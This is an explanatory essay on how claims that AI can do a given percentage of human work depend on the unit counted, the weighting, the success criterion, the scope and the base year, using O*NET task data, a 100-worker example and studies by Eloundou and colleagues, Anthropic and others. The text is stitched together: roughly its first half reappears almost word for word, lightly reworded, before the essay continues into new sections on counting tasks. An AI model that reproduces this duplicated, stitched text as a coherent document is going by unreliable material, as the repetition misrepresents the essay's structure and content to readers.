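# Tasks, hours, jobs, wages or value added: the unit of work in AI automation thresholds

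## What a claim about "X% of work" is made of

Statements that artificial intelligence (AI) can do some percentage of human work are common. Economists use these percentages to judge which workers a new technology may affect, and forecasters use them to mark the point at which AI starts to transform the economy. AI companies include them in their safety policies as capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability that trigger a decision, a safeguard or a forecast's resolution. The percentage depends heavily on what its author counts. The same AI system can cover 60% of the tasks in an economy, 47% of the working hours and 30% of the jobs, so two people who quote different figures may fully agree about what the system can do.

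A claim that AI can do X% of work has five parts. The unit is what the author counts: tasks, hours, jobs, wages or value added. The weight is how much each task or job counts in the total. The success criterion is the rule for deciding whether AI "can do" a piece of work, including the required quality, reliability and cost, and how much human help is allowed. The scope is the work being considered, such as all work, only remote work, or the work of one firm. The base year determines whose tasks and pay go into the total, since both change over time. Someone who says only that AI will soon do half of all work leaves most of these parts unspecified.

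Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, specified the parts of such a claim with unusual care. Davidson wanted to know how many years would pass between AI that "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks" and AI that could automate all of them. The unit is the task, the weight is each task's economic value, and the base year is 2020. The scope is cognitive work, which Davidson defines broadly as anything that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's job has a cognitive part. The success criterion, expressed by "readily", is that organizations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes the AI needs, and could finish them within one year if they made it a priority. In Davidson's terms, AI can perform a task if it is capable enough, but it can automate the task only if people can also run enough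 copies to replace every human who does it.

Davidson notes that even this definition has problems. The percentage is hard to measure in practice, the economy has no fixed set of tasks, and the cost at which AI must do the work is unspecified.

### O*NET and the five units

Counting tasks requires a list of them, and most research on AI and work builds on the one in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. A task in O*NET is a one-line description of an activity within an occupation. The cardiologist's list includes calculating valve areas from blood flow measurements and answering patients' questions about their health. The file of these descriptions, *Task Statements*, has 18,838 rows in the August 2026 release. Most of the studies below use slightly older releases; the February 2026 release listed 18,796 tasks.

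Workers in each occupation rate its tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. A task is "core" if at least 67% of them rate it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more out of 5; the rest are "supplemental". Some of these ratings are newer than others. The August release included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), while 912 occupations have data from workers and occupational experts.

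Nobody asks the workers how long a task takes, and the listed tasks have no standard size, so the valve calculation and the conversation with the patient count as one task each. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the frequency ratings to estimate how unevenly work is divided among a job's tasks, which a plain count of tasks ignores. The median occupation in its data has 19 tasks, and the three largest take up about 31% of the work on average.

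So researchers have used other units. Measuring work in hours requires each task's time share, the fraction of an occupation's working hours spent on it. Counting jobs means counting each worker whole, which requires a further rule about how much of the job AI must be able to do. Multiplying hours by wages converts them into money, and the total is the wage bill, the pay of everyone in scope. Value added is the value of output minus the value of bought-in inputs, and its sum over the whole economy is roughly GDP. It is larger than the wage bill because it also includes profits and the return on machines, buildings and land.

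AI researchers also use a measure expressed in hours, the time horizon, which is easy to confuse with a time share. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with the example of a writer who may need many hours to write one chapter, which is the length of the task, but writes for only a few hours a day, which determines writing's share of the working day. We therefore can't work out what percentage of work an AI can do just from knowing that it can finish ten-hour tasks.

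### One hundred workers, five answers

In an example economy, 100 people all work equal hours. Fifty are care workers who earn $20 an hour. AI can do two of their five tasks, such as keeping client records, and those two take 10% of their time. Thirty are clerks who earn $25 an hour, and AI can do all five of their tasks. The other twenty are engineers who earn $75 an hour. AI can do five of their ten tasks, and those five take 60% of their time. Wages make up 60% of value added. The table gives the totals for one hour in which everybody works.

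| What AI can do | 50 care workers | 30 clerks | 20 engineers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Hours | 50 × 10% = 5 | 30 × 100% = 30 | 20 × 60% = 12 | 47 of 100 | 47% |
| Entire jobs | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Wages | 5 × $20 = $100 | 30 × $25 = $750 | 12 × $75 = $900 | $1,750 of $3,250 | 54% |
| Value added | $100 | $750 | $900 | $1,750 of $5,417 ($3,250 ÷ 0.6) | 32% |

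Suppose a safety policy set a capability threshold at "50% of work". This AI would exceed the threshold if work were measured by tasks or wages, but not if it were measured by hours, jobs or value added, so either answer could be reported accurately.

The count of jobs is even less definite, because it depends on the cutoff. AI could do the whole job only for the clerks, who are 30% of the workers. But it could do at least half of the tasks for 50% of the workers (the clerks and the engineers), and at least one task for all 100. Any of these percentages could accurately be given as the share of workers whom this AI "affects", so a writer can choose the one that makes a headline alarming or soothing.

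The value-added row divides the pay for the covered hours by total value added, which assumes that AI replaces none of what machines, buildings and land contribute. The share therefore could not exceed 60%, even if AI did every task of every worker. The row also describes the economy before AI does these tasks, and a task's share of value tends to shrink once AI does it cheaply.

### The formula, and why the units disagree

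All five rows come from one formula. Give each item a weight and a can-do score, where the score is 1 if AI meets the success criterion, 0 if it does not, and something in between if the author allows partial credit. Then:

share = sum of (weight × can-do score) ÷ sum of weights

In the task row, the items are the 20 tasks, each with a weight of 1. For hours, a task's weight is the number of people in the occupation times the task's time share. For wages, that weight is multiplied by hourly pay. In the jobs row, the items are workers, each with a weight of 1, and a worker scores 1 only if AI can do all of that worker's tasks. Value added uses the wage weights and includes one more item, the income that does not go to workers, which scores 0. Bouquet and Sheffi use the same formula within a single occupation, and their weights are task shares that sum to one, so no division is needed.

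A little algebra then gives the gap between a weighted share and the plain share of tasks. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

average of (weight × score) = average weight × average score + Cov(weight, score)

Divide both sides by the average weight. The left side becomes the weighted share. The average score is simply the plain share of tasks, which leaves:

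weighted share = plain task share + Cov(weight, score) ÷ average weight

The covariance is positive when the tasks that AI can do carry more weight than the average task, for example because they take longer or are better paid. The weighted share is then higher than the plain one. When these tasks carry less weight than average, the covariance is negative and the weighted share is lower.

In the example, the 20 tasks have an average weight of 5 hours. The average of weight times score is 47 ÷ 20 = 2.35, and the product of the averages is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the covariance is −0.65. Dividing by the average weight of 5 gives a correction of −0.13, which lowers the figure from 60% to 47%. The correction is negative because the twelve tasks that AI can do are shorter, averaging 3.9 hours each, compared with 6.6 for the other eight.

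The same identity converts a share of hours into a share of wages, with hourly pay as the weight. An hour of work that AI can do pays about $37 here, because engineers work so many of those hours, while an hour that it cannot do pays about $28. This raises the share from 47% of hours to 54% of wages.

Real data have gaps of this kind. Bouquet and Sheffi looked at tasks that a language model could speed up if someone built it into other software. Those tasks make up 42% of US labor input in their sample and about 52% of the wage bill, which implies that an hour spent on them pays nearly a quarter more than the average hour. They spread each occupation's pay evenly over its hours, as the example above does, so the whole difference comes from which occupations do the tasks. The gap can be much wider for single occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that AI could speed up 44% of a massage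 therapist's tasks, counting core tasks double. These tasks, mostly things like treatment plans and records, fill only 16% of the working day by their estimate.

Weighting tasks by hours or wages makes no difference when AI can do none of them or all of them, because every task then has the same score and the score's covariance with any weight is zero. The choice of weight can matter most in the middle of the scale. A count of entire jobs can still give a very different result near the top, because an AI that could do 95% of the tasks in every occupation would cover no job completely.

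Even studies that agree on a unit can weight tasks differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that combine O*NET tasks into occupations and found that nearly every one used its own weighting scheme. Acemoglu and Autor weighted tasks by importance, Webb averaged frequency, importance and relevance, Eloundou and colleagues counted a supplemental task as half a core task, and Tamkin and McCrory asked a language model how long people spend on each task. Importance is a poor proxy for time. Barbers rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they presumably spend far longer cutting hair.

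### What counts as "can do"

Someone has to decide the can-do score, taken as given so far, and that decision can change the result as much as the choice of unit does.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the percentage depends on the quality required. In the study, 41 language models attempted realistic examples of more than 6,600 text-based O*NET tasks, and people with experience of the work graded the outputs from 1 to 9 as a manager might see them. A 7 means that the output is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matches an average worker, and a 9 that it is better than that. Across all models and tasks, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The models, outputs and graders were the same throughout, so the 33-point spread comes from the choice of criterion alone. The percentages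 are out of date, since the newest models in the sample came out in 2025 and the success rate was rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

All three figures count only outputs that were useful without human editing. Outputs that scored 4 to 6 were useful once a person had revised them, so counting them would raise the figures further. The figures are also success rates, not percentages of tasks. A 60% rate could come from an AI that always succeeds at three tasks in five and always fails at the others, or from one that succeeds 60% of the time at every task. An employer could hand some tasks over completely to the first AI, but would need someone to check all of the second one's work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with this in its January 2026 Economic Index by weighting the tasks that Claude covers in each occupation by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important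 they are to the job.

The most common criterion in the research, exposure, is weaker than any of these. It is an estimate that AI could do a task or speed it up substantially. Most studies borrow the version from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in which a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A person may still be doing the other half. If the scores in the 100-worker example were exposure scores of this sort, 47% of hours would be exposed, but the rule would guarantee a saving of only about 24% of hours.

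Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, complained in a literature review that much of this research does not carefully separate full automation of a task from partial automation, or from deskilling, where the technology lets a less skilled person do the task. It also found that the measures barely agree about which occupations are automatable. Even in the closest pair of AI-focused measures it compared, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other.

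Some tasks would go twice as fast with today's AI alone, and others only if somebody first built the right software around it. The percentage also depends on how much the second kind counts. Eloundou and colleagues scored each of those tasks one half. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rebuilt the measure with newer models and tried every score from 0 to 1. Its main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 original did when the score is one half, but more when it is zero. The paper says no data can settle which score to use, which seems right because the disagreement is over how much unbuilt software should count today, not what AI can do.

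The 100-worker economy is just as sensitive. If the engineers' five tasks all need software that does not exist yet, AI covers 54% of wages when those tasks get full credit, 40% when they get half credit, and 26% when they get none.

### Which work, and in which year

Forecasters often limit their claims to remote work because robots lag behind language models. Epoch AI defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. In *AI Timelines*, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discuss when AI could automate 99% of "currently fully remote jobs", a phrase that sets both the scope and the base year.

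Narrowing the scope can change the order of the units as well as the size of the figures. Limiting the example to remote workers removes the care workers, who have to be there in person. AI then covers 67% of the remaining tasks, 84% of the hours, 60% of the jobs and 73% of the wages. The share of hours is now well above the share of tasks. It was well below when the care workers were included, because they spend long days on tasks that AI cannot do. In a firm that employs only the engineers, the figures are 50% of tasks, 60% of hours and no jobs. Safety policies that deal with AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI, have a scope about this narrow.

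The way researchers select tasks can also narrow a claim's scope, and this is easy to miss. Mertens and colleagues kept only O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Their 60% is therefore a share of a pool that excludes purely physical work, and quoting it as a share of all work is wrong by a wide margin. The choice of technology can also narrow the scope. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) cites research that found high exposure among gas plant operators and railroad conductors, whom measures built around language models miss.

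Base years deserve more attention than they get. Davidson's report weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, while a summary of it, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses 2022. That two-year gap probably matters little, but a longer gap, or a period of faster change, could matter a lot because automation changes what work there is.

Suppose AI takes over all the clerical work in the example and the 30 clerks retrain as care workers. The economy now has 80 care workers and 20 engineers. The same AI covers 8 + 12 = 20 of every 100 hours that people currently work, down from 47, but it still covers 47 of every 100 hours of the original work. If a threshold has no base year, AI could therefore get further from meeting it as it spreads. Even when AI can do everything that people did in 2020, everyone might be doing other work. A fixed base year avoids this problem,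 but the total then describes an economy that no longer exists.

OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that workers use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and that some of these tasks become a regular part of how they use it. If that continues, a job could broaden while its title stays the same, so job titles are little help in noticing the change.

### What AI could do, what people use it for, and what people stop doing

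A percentage of work may describe what AI could do, what people use it for, or what people no longer do. Everything above concerns what AI could do. *Who Delegates to AI?* lists four steps, in order: technical capability, the availability of finished products, observed use, and real adoption, where AI has become part of how people work. The share of work shrinks at each step, since, for example, a capable model doesn't help workers whose employer hasn't bought it. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), critics of exposure research mostly object either to how it gets from tasks to occupations or to the gap between theoretical exposure and observed use.

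Anthropic measured that gap in March 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94%, while use of Claude covered 33%. Anthropic's researchers think a language model could speed up authorizing drug refills and sending the prescription details to pharmacies, for example, but they had not seen Claude do it. They suggest that such tasks lag because of legal constraints, the need for special software and the need for human checks.

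I think few would doubt that the gap is real, but its size depends a good deal on the method. Anthropic counted a task as covered only if it was already feasible according to the 2023 exposure ratings, and gave half weight to use in which Claude assists a person rather than completing the task alone. The count excludes work that people do with other companies' models.

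## What a claim about "X% of work" is made of

Economists, forecasters and AI companies often state that artificial intelligence (AI) can do some percentage of human work. Economists use such percentages to judge which workers a new technology may affect, and forecasters use them to mark when AI starts to transform the economy. AI companies use them in their safety policies to set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability that trigger a decision, a safeguard or a forecast's resolution. The number depends heavily on what its author counts. The same AI system can cover 60% of the tasks in an economy, 47% of the working hours and 30% of the jobs, so two people who quote different figures may agree completely about what the system can do.

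A claim about "X% of work" has five parts. The unit is what the author counts: tasks, hours, jobs, wages or value added. The weight is how much each task or job counts in the total. The success criterion defines when AI "can do" a piece of work, including the quality, reliability and cost it must reach and how much human help it may have. The scope is the work covered, such as all work, only remote work, or the work of one firm. The base year is the year whose tasks and pay go into the total, since both change over time. The statement that AI will soon do half of all work leaves most of these parts unspecified.

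Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines the threshold with unusual care. Davidson asks how many years would pass between AI that "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks" and AI that could automate all of them. The unit is the task, weighted by its economic value in 2020. The scope is cognitive work, which Davidson defines broadly to include anything that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does, so even a plumber's job has a cognitive part. The success criterion is that AI could "readily" automate the task, which means that organizations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes and could finish them within one year if they made it a priority. Davidson also distinguishes performing a task, which only requires AI to be capable enough, from automating it, which also requires that people can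 run enough copies to replace every human who does it.

Davidson acknowledges that even this definition has problems. The percentage is hard to measure in practice, the economy has no fixed set of tasks, and the definition doesn't specify the cost at which AI must do the work.

### O*NET and the five units

Counting tasks requires a written list of them, and most research on AI and work builds on the one in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. A task in O*NET is a one-line description of an activity within an occupation. The cardiologist's list, for example, includes calculating valve areas from blood flow measurements and answering patients' questions about their health. The file of these descriptions, *Task Statements*, has 18,838 rows in the August 2026 release. Most of the studies below use slightly older releases; the February 2026 release had 18,796 tasks.

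Workers rate the tasks in their occupation for relevance, importance and frequency. A task is "core" if at least 67% of those workers rate it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5; the rest are "supplemental". The ratings differ in age. The August release added new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), while 912 have data from workers and occupational experts.

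Workers aren't asked how long each task takes, and the listed tasks have no standard size. A plain count therefore gives the valve calculation and the conversation with the patient equal weight. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the frequency ratings to estimate how unevenly work is divided among the tasks in a job. The median occupation in its data has 19 tasks, and on average the three largest take up about 31% of the work.

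So researchers have used other units. Hours are calculated from each task's time share, the fraction of an occupation's working hours that people spend on it. A count of jobs counts each worker as a whole, so it needs a rule for how much of a job AI must be able to do for the job to count. Multiplying hours by hourly pay gives wages, which add up to the wage bill, the total pay of everyone in scope. Value added is the value of output minus that of bought-in inputs, and summed over the whole economy it is roughly GDP. It is larger than the wage bill because it also includes profits and the return on machines, buildings and land.

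A time share is easy to confuse with a time horizon, another measure that AI researchers express in hours. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. An author, for example, may need many hours to write one chapter but write for only a few hours a day. So we can't infer what percentage of work an AI can do from the fact that it can finish ten-hour tasks.

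### One hundred workers, five answers

An example economy has 100 people who all work equal hours. Fifty are care workers who earn $20 an hour. AI can do two of the five tasks in their occupation, including keeping client records, and those two take 10% of their time. Thirty are clerks who earn $25 an hour, and AI can do all five of their tasks. The other twenty are engineers who earn $75 an hour. AI can do five of their ten tasks, and those five take 60% of their time. Wages make up 60% of value added. The table gives the totals for one hour in which everybody works.

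| What AI can do | 50 care workers | 30 clerks | 20 engineers | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Hours | 50 × 10% = 5 | 30 × 100% = 30 | 20 × 60% = 12 | 47 of 100 | 47% |
| Entire jobs | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Wages | 5 × $20 = $100 | 30 × $25 = $750 | 12 × $75 = $900 | $1,750 of $3,250 | 54% |
| Value added | $100 | $750 | $900 | $1,750 of $5,417 ($3,250 ÷ 0.6) | 32% |

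Suppose a safety policy set a capability threshold at "50% of work". This AI would exceed the threshold if work were measured by tasks or wages, but not by hours, jobs or value added, so accurate reporting could produce either answer.

The count of jobs is even less definite, because it depends on the cutoff. Only the 30 clerks have jobs that AI could do entirely, but 50 workers (the clerks and the engineers) have at least half of their tasks covered, and all 100 have at least one. A writer could therefore truthfully say that this AI "affects" 30%, 50% or 100% of workers, and could choose the figure that makes a headline alarming or reassuring.

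The value-added row divides the pay for the covered hours by total value added, which assumes that AI replaces none of what machines, buildings and land contribute. The share could therefore never pass 60%, even if AI did every task of every worker. The row also describes the economy before AI takes over any tasks, and a task's share of value tends to shrink once AI does it cheaply.

### The formula, and why the units disagree

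All five rows come from one formula. Give each item a weight and a can-do score, where the score is 1 if AI meets the success criterion, 0 if it does not, and something in between if the author allows partial credit. Then:

share = sum of (weight × can-do score) ÷ sum of weights

In the task row, the items are the 20 tasks, and each has a weight of 1. In the hours row, a task's weight is the number of people in the occupation times the task's time share. The wage row multiplies that weight by hourly pay. In the jobs row, the items are workers, each with a weight of 1, and a worker scores 1 only if AI can do all of their tasks. The value-added row keeps the wage weights and adds one item, the income that does not go to workers, with a score of 0. Bouquet and Sheffi use the same formula within a single occupation. Their weights are task shares that sum to one, so no division is needed.

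A little algebra then gives the gap between a weighted share and the plain share of tasks. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so:

average of (weight × score) = average weight × average score + Cov(weight, score)

Divide both sides by the average weight. The left side becomes the weighted share. The average score is simply the plain share of tasks, which leaves:

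weighted share = plain task share + Cov(weight, score) ÷ average weight

The covariance is positive when the tasks AI can do carry more weight than the average task, as they do when they are longer or better paid, and the weighted share is then higher than the plain one. When these tasks are shorter or worse paid than average, the covariance is negative and the weighted share is lower.

In the example, the 20 tasks have an average weight of 5 hours. The average of weight times score is 47 ÷ 20 = 2.35, and the product of the averages is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the covariance is −0.65. Dividing by the average weight of 5 gives a correction of −0.13, which lowers the figure from 60% of tasks to 47% of hours. The correction is negative because the twelve tasks that AI can do take 3.9 hours each on average, while the other eight take 6.6.

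The same identity converts a share of hours into a share of wages, with pay as the weight. An hour of work that AI can do pays about $37 here, because so many of those hours belong to engineers, while an hour that it cannot do pays about $28. The work AI can do therefore makes up 47% of hours but 54% of wages.

Gaps of this kind appear in real data. In Bouquet and Sheffi's sample, the tasks that a language model could speed up if it were built into other software make up 42% of US labor input and about 52% of the wage bill, which implies that an hour spent on them pays over a fifth more than the average hour. They spread each occupation's pay evenly over its hours, as the example above does, so all of the difference comes from which occupations do the tasks. The gap can be much wider for single occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that AI could speed up 44% of a massage therapist's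 tasks, counting core tasks double, but these tasks, such as treatment plans and records, fill only an estimated 16% of the working day.

Weighting tasks by hours or wages makes no difference when AI can do none of them or all of them, because every task then has the same score and the score's covariance with any weight is zero. The choice of weight can matter most in the middle of the scale. A count of entire jobs is an exception, because an AI that could do 95% of the tasks in every occupation would still cover no job completely.

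Agreeing on a unit does not settle how to weight the tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that aggregate tasks into occupations and found nearly as many weighting schemes as studies. Acemoglu and Autor weighted tasks by importance, Webb averaged frequency, importance and relevance, Eloundou and colleagues counted a supplemental task as half a core task, and Tamkin and McCrory asked a language model how long people spend on each task. Importance is a poor proxy for time. Barbers rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they presumably spend far longer cutting hair.

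### What counts as "can do"

Someone has to decide the can-do score, which has so far been taken as given. That decision can change the result as much as the choice of unit does.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how the share of work AI can do depends on the criterion for success. They collected answers from 41 language models to realistic examples of more than 6,600 text-based O*NET tasks, and asked people with experience of the work to grade them from 1 to 9 as a manager might. A 7 means the output is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matches an average worker, and a 9 that it is better than that. Across all models and tasks, 60% of the outputs scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The models, outputs and graders were the same throughout, so only the criterion changed. The 33-point spread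 between the loosest and strictest criteria matters more than the levels, which are out of date by now because the newest models in the sample came out in 2025 and the success rate was rising by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

All three figures exclude work that a person had to edit. Outputs that scored 4 to 6 were useful after revision, so counting them would give an even higher number. The figures are also success rates, not percentages of tasks. A 60% success rate could come from an AI that always succeeds at three tasks in five and always fails at the others, or from one that succeeds three times in five at every task. An employer could hand some tasks over completely to the first AI, but somebody would have to check all of the second one's work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dealt with this in its January 2026 Economic Index by weighting the tasks that Claude covers in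 each occupation by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job.

The most common criterion in the research, exposure, is weaker than any of these. It is an estimate that AI could do a task or speed it up substantially. Many studies borrow their definition from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who count a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A person may still spend up to half the original time on it. If the scores in the 100-worker example were exposure scores of this sort, 47% of hours would be exposed, but the definition would guarantee a saving of only about 24% of all hours.

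Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed this literature and criticized much of it for not carefully separating full automation of a task from partial automation, or from deskilling, where the technology lets a less skilled person do the task. The reviewers also found little agreement between measures of which occupations are automatable. Even in the most closely correlated pair of AI-focused measures they compared, one explained only 8% of the variation in the other.

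The percentage also depends on partial credit. Some tasks would go twice as fast with today's AI alone, and others only if somebody first built the right software around it. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that need that software a score of one half. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the measure with newer models and tried values from 0 to 1. Compared with the 2023 original, their calibrated index gives a lower count of exposed workers at one half and a higher count at zero. They say no data can settle which value to use, and they seem right, because people can agree on everything that AI does today and still disagree about how much credit unbuilt software should get.

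The 100-worker economy is just as sensitive. If the engineers' five tasks all need software that does not exist yet, AI covers 54% of wages with full credit for those tasks, 40% with half credit and 26% with none.

### Which work, and in which year

Forecasters often limit their claims to remote work because robots lag behind language models. Epoch AI defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. In *AI Timelines*, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed when AI could automate 99% of "currently fully remote jobs". That phrase specifies both which jobs count and the base year.

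Narrowing the scope can change how the units rank, as well as raise or lower the figures. If the example is limited to remote workers, which excludes the care workers, AI covers 67% of the tasks, 84% of the hours, 60% of the jobs and 73% of the wages. The share of hours is now well above the share of tasks. With the care workers included it was well below, because they work long days on tasks that AI cannot do. For a firm that employs only the engineers, the figures are 50% of tasks, 60% of hours and no jobs. A threshold for AI research automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI, may have a scope about this narrow.

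Task selection can also limit a claim's scope in ways that are easy to miss. Mertens and colleagues kept only O*NET tasks for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Their 60% is therefore a share of a pool that excludes purely physical work, and quoting it as a percentage of all work is a mistake. The choice of technology also limits scope. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) cites research that found high exposure among gas plant operators and railroad conductors, whom measures built around language models overlook.

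Base years deserve more attention than they get. Davidson's report weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, while a summary of it, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, uses 2022. Those two years probably make little difference. Over a longer period, or one of faster change, the difference could be large, because automation itself changes what work there is.

Suppose that AI takes over all the clerical work in the example and the 30 clerks retrain as care workers. The economy now has 80 care workers and 20 engineers. The same AI covers 8 + 12 = 20 of every 100 hours that people currently work, down from 47, though it still covers 47 of every 100 hours of the original work. A threshold with no base year could therefore become harder to reach as AI spreads, and by the time AI can do everything that people did in 2020, everyone might be doing something else.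 A fixed base year avoids this, but the total then describes an economy that no longer exists.

The change is hard to see from job titles. OpenAI's study *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) describes workers who use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation. Some of these tasks become a regular part of how they use AI. If that continues, a job could broaden while its title stays the same.

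### What AI could do, what people use it for, and what people stop doing

Everything above concerns what AI could do, but a percentage of work may instead describe what people use AI for or what they no longer do because of it. *Who Delegates to AI?* sets out four successive stages: technical capability, the availability of finished products, observed use, and real adoption, where AI has become part of how people work. Workers cannot benefit from a capable model if their employer has not bought it. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), critics of exposure research mostly focus on either how it gets from tasks to occupations or the gap between theoretical exposure and observed use.

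Anthropic measured that gap in March 2026. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94%, while use of Claude covered 33%. For example, the 2023 ratings list authorizing drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies as a fully exposed task. Anthropic's researchers thought the rating was correct, but they had not seen Claude do the task. Legal limits, special software and the need for human checks can all slow the use of AI for such tasks.

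The gap is surely real, but much of its size comes from the method. Anthropic counted a task as covered only if the 2023 ratings had already called it feasible, and gave half weight to use in which Claude assists a person rather than completing the task alone. It did not count work people do with other companies' models.

Usage logs also over-represent the people who like the product. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment but generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude (Yin and Ogut, 2026, *Who Uses AI?*). Food preparation workers are 8.8% of employment and generate 0.7% of conversations. A nationally representative survey avoids this bias. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran one for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* and called adoption "widespread but shallow", meaning that workers use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations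 and tasks fewer than half of the workers use it.

Yin and Ogut note that such logs carry little information about workers and tasks that AI has already displaced, and much more about people whom AI helps with work they still do. Measuring displacement requires employment data, in which Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, a result only just statistically significant. Some of those who did not start such jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to school.

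OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists several reasons why exposure and displacement can differ: customers may want a human, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, and lower costs may raise demand so far that employment grows. In the 100-worker economy, AI could do 30 jobs entirely, but more or fewer than 30 people could lose their jobs. All 30 clerks might stay if the law required a person to sign the forms. Twelve of the 20 engineers could lose their jobs even though AI can't do any of those jobs from end to end, because 8 people could do the remaining work if firms wanted only as much engineering as before. To keep all 20 busy, demand for engineering would have to grow to two and a half times its current level.

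## Counting tasks

Economists count tasks because a new technology usually takes over some of the tasks in a job, and seldom all of them. A new program may handle a bookkeeper's invoices, for example, but not the rest of the bookkeeper's work. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), explains the standard economic model, in which a firm gives each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. All the tasks still have to be done, just as a car with perfect welding still needs brakes. As machines get better or cheaper, more tasks switch to them, so a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

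One alternative to counting tasks is to judge whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne did in a 2017 study. They labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to score 702. The model scored cooks and waiters as highly automatable, but the score doesn't show which part of a waiter's job a machine would do. With a task count, a reader can look up the label on a single task and disagree with it.

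### How the 2023 count worked

Most later task counts follow the model of *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper starts with the 19,265 tasks in the O*NET release of the time and 2,087 "detailed work activities", broader descriptions that several occupations can share.

Raters then labeled the tasks using the halving test described earlier. They counted quality as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. They labeled a task E1, direct exposure, if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, E2 if that would require more software built on top of the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. Tasks that needed image tools had their own label, which the analysis merged with E2. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because annotators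 could interpret it easily, and set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

The researchers collected two sets of labels. For the human set, they labeled the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors with experience reviewing OpenAI's models labeled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 produced the second set, with one label for every task.

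The last step is to take a weighted average of the task scores. E1 scores 1 and E0 scores 0, while E2 scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how much credit unbuilt software gets. For example, an occupation might have three core tasks (weight 1) labeled E1, E2 and E0, and two supplemental tasks (weight 0.5) labeled E1 and E0. The weights add up to 4. With half credit for E2, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50%. With no credit it is 37.5%, and with full credit 62.5%.

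The headline results are these raters' judgments of the US workforce in early 2023. A language model alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks. With added software, the share rose to 47% by the human labels and 56% by GPT-4's. Giving half credit for tasks that needed added software, the study put 80% of workers in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% in occupations with at least half exposed. People often quote the 80%, which is a count of workers above a very low cutoff and a poor measure of how much work AI can do. The choice of credit matters even more for the stricter cutoff. By the human labels, 3% of workers had over half of their tasks exposed when only the model counted, and up to 49% did with full credit for added software.

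Human and GPT-4 labels matched on direct exposure 81% of the time. Each set marked only about one task in seven as directly exposed, so random labelling at those rates would produce a match about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets was 0.22. They agree much more closely when averaged over whole occupations with credit for software, which is how most people use them.

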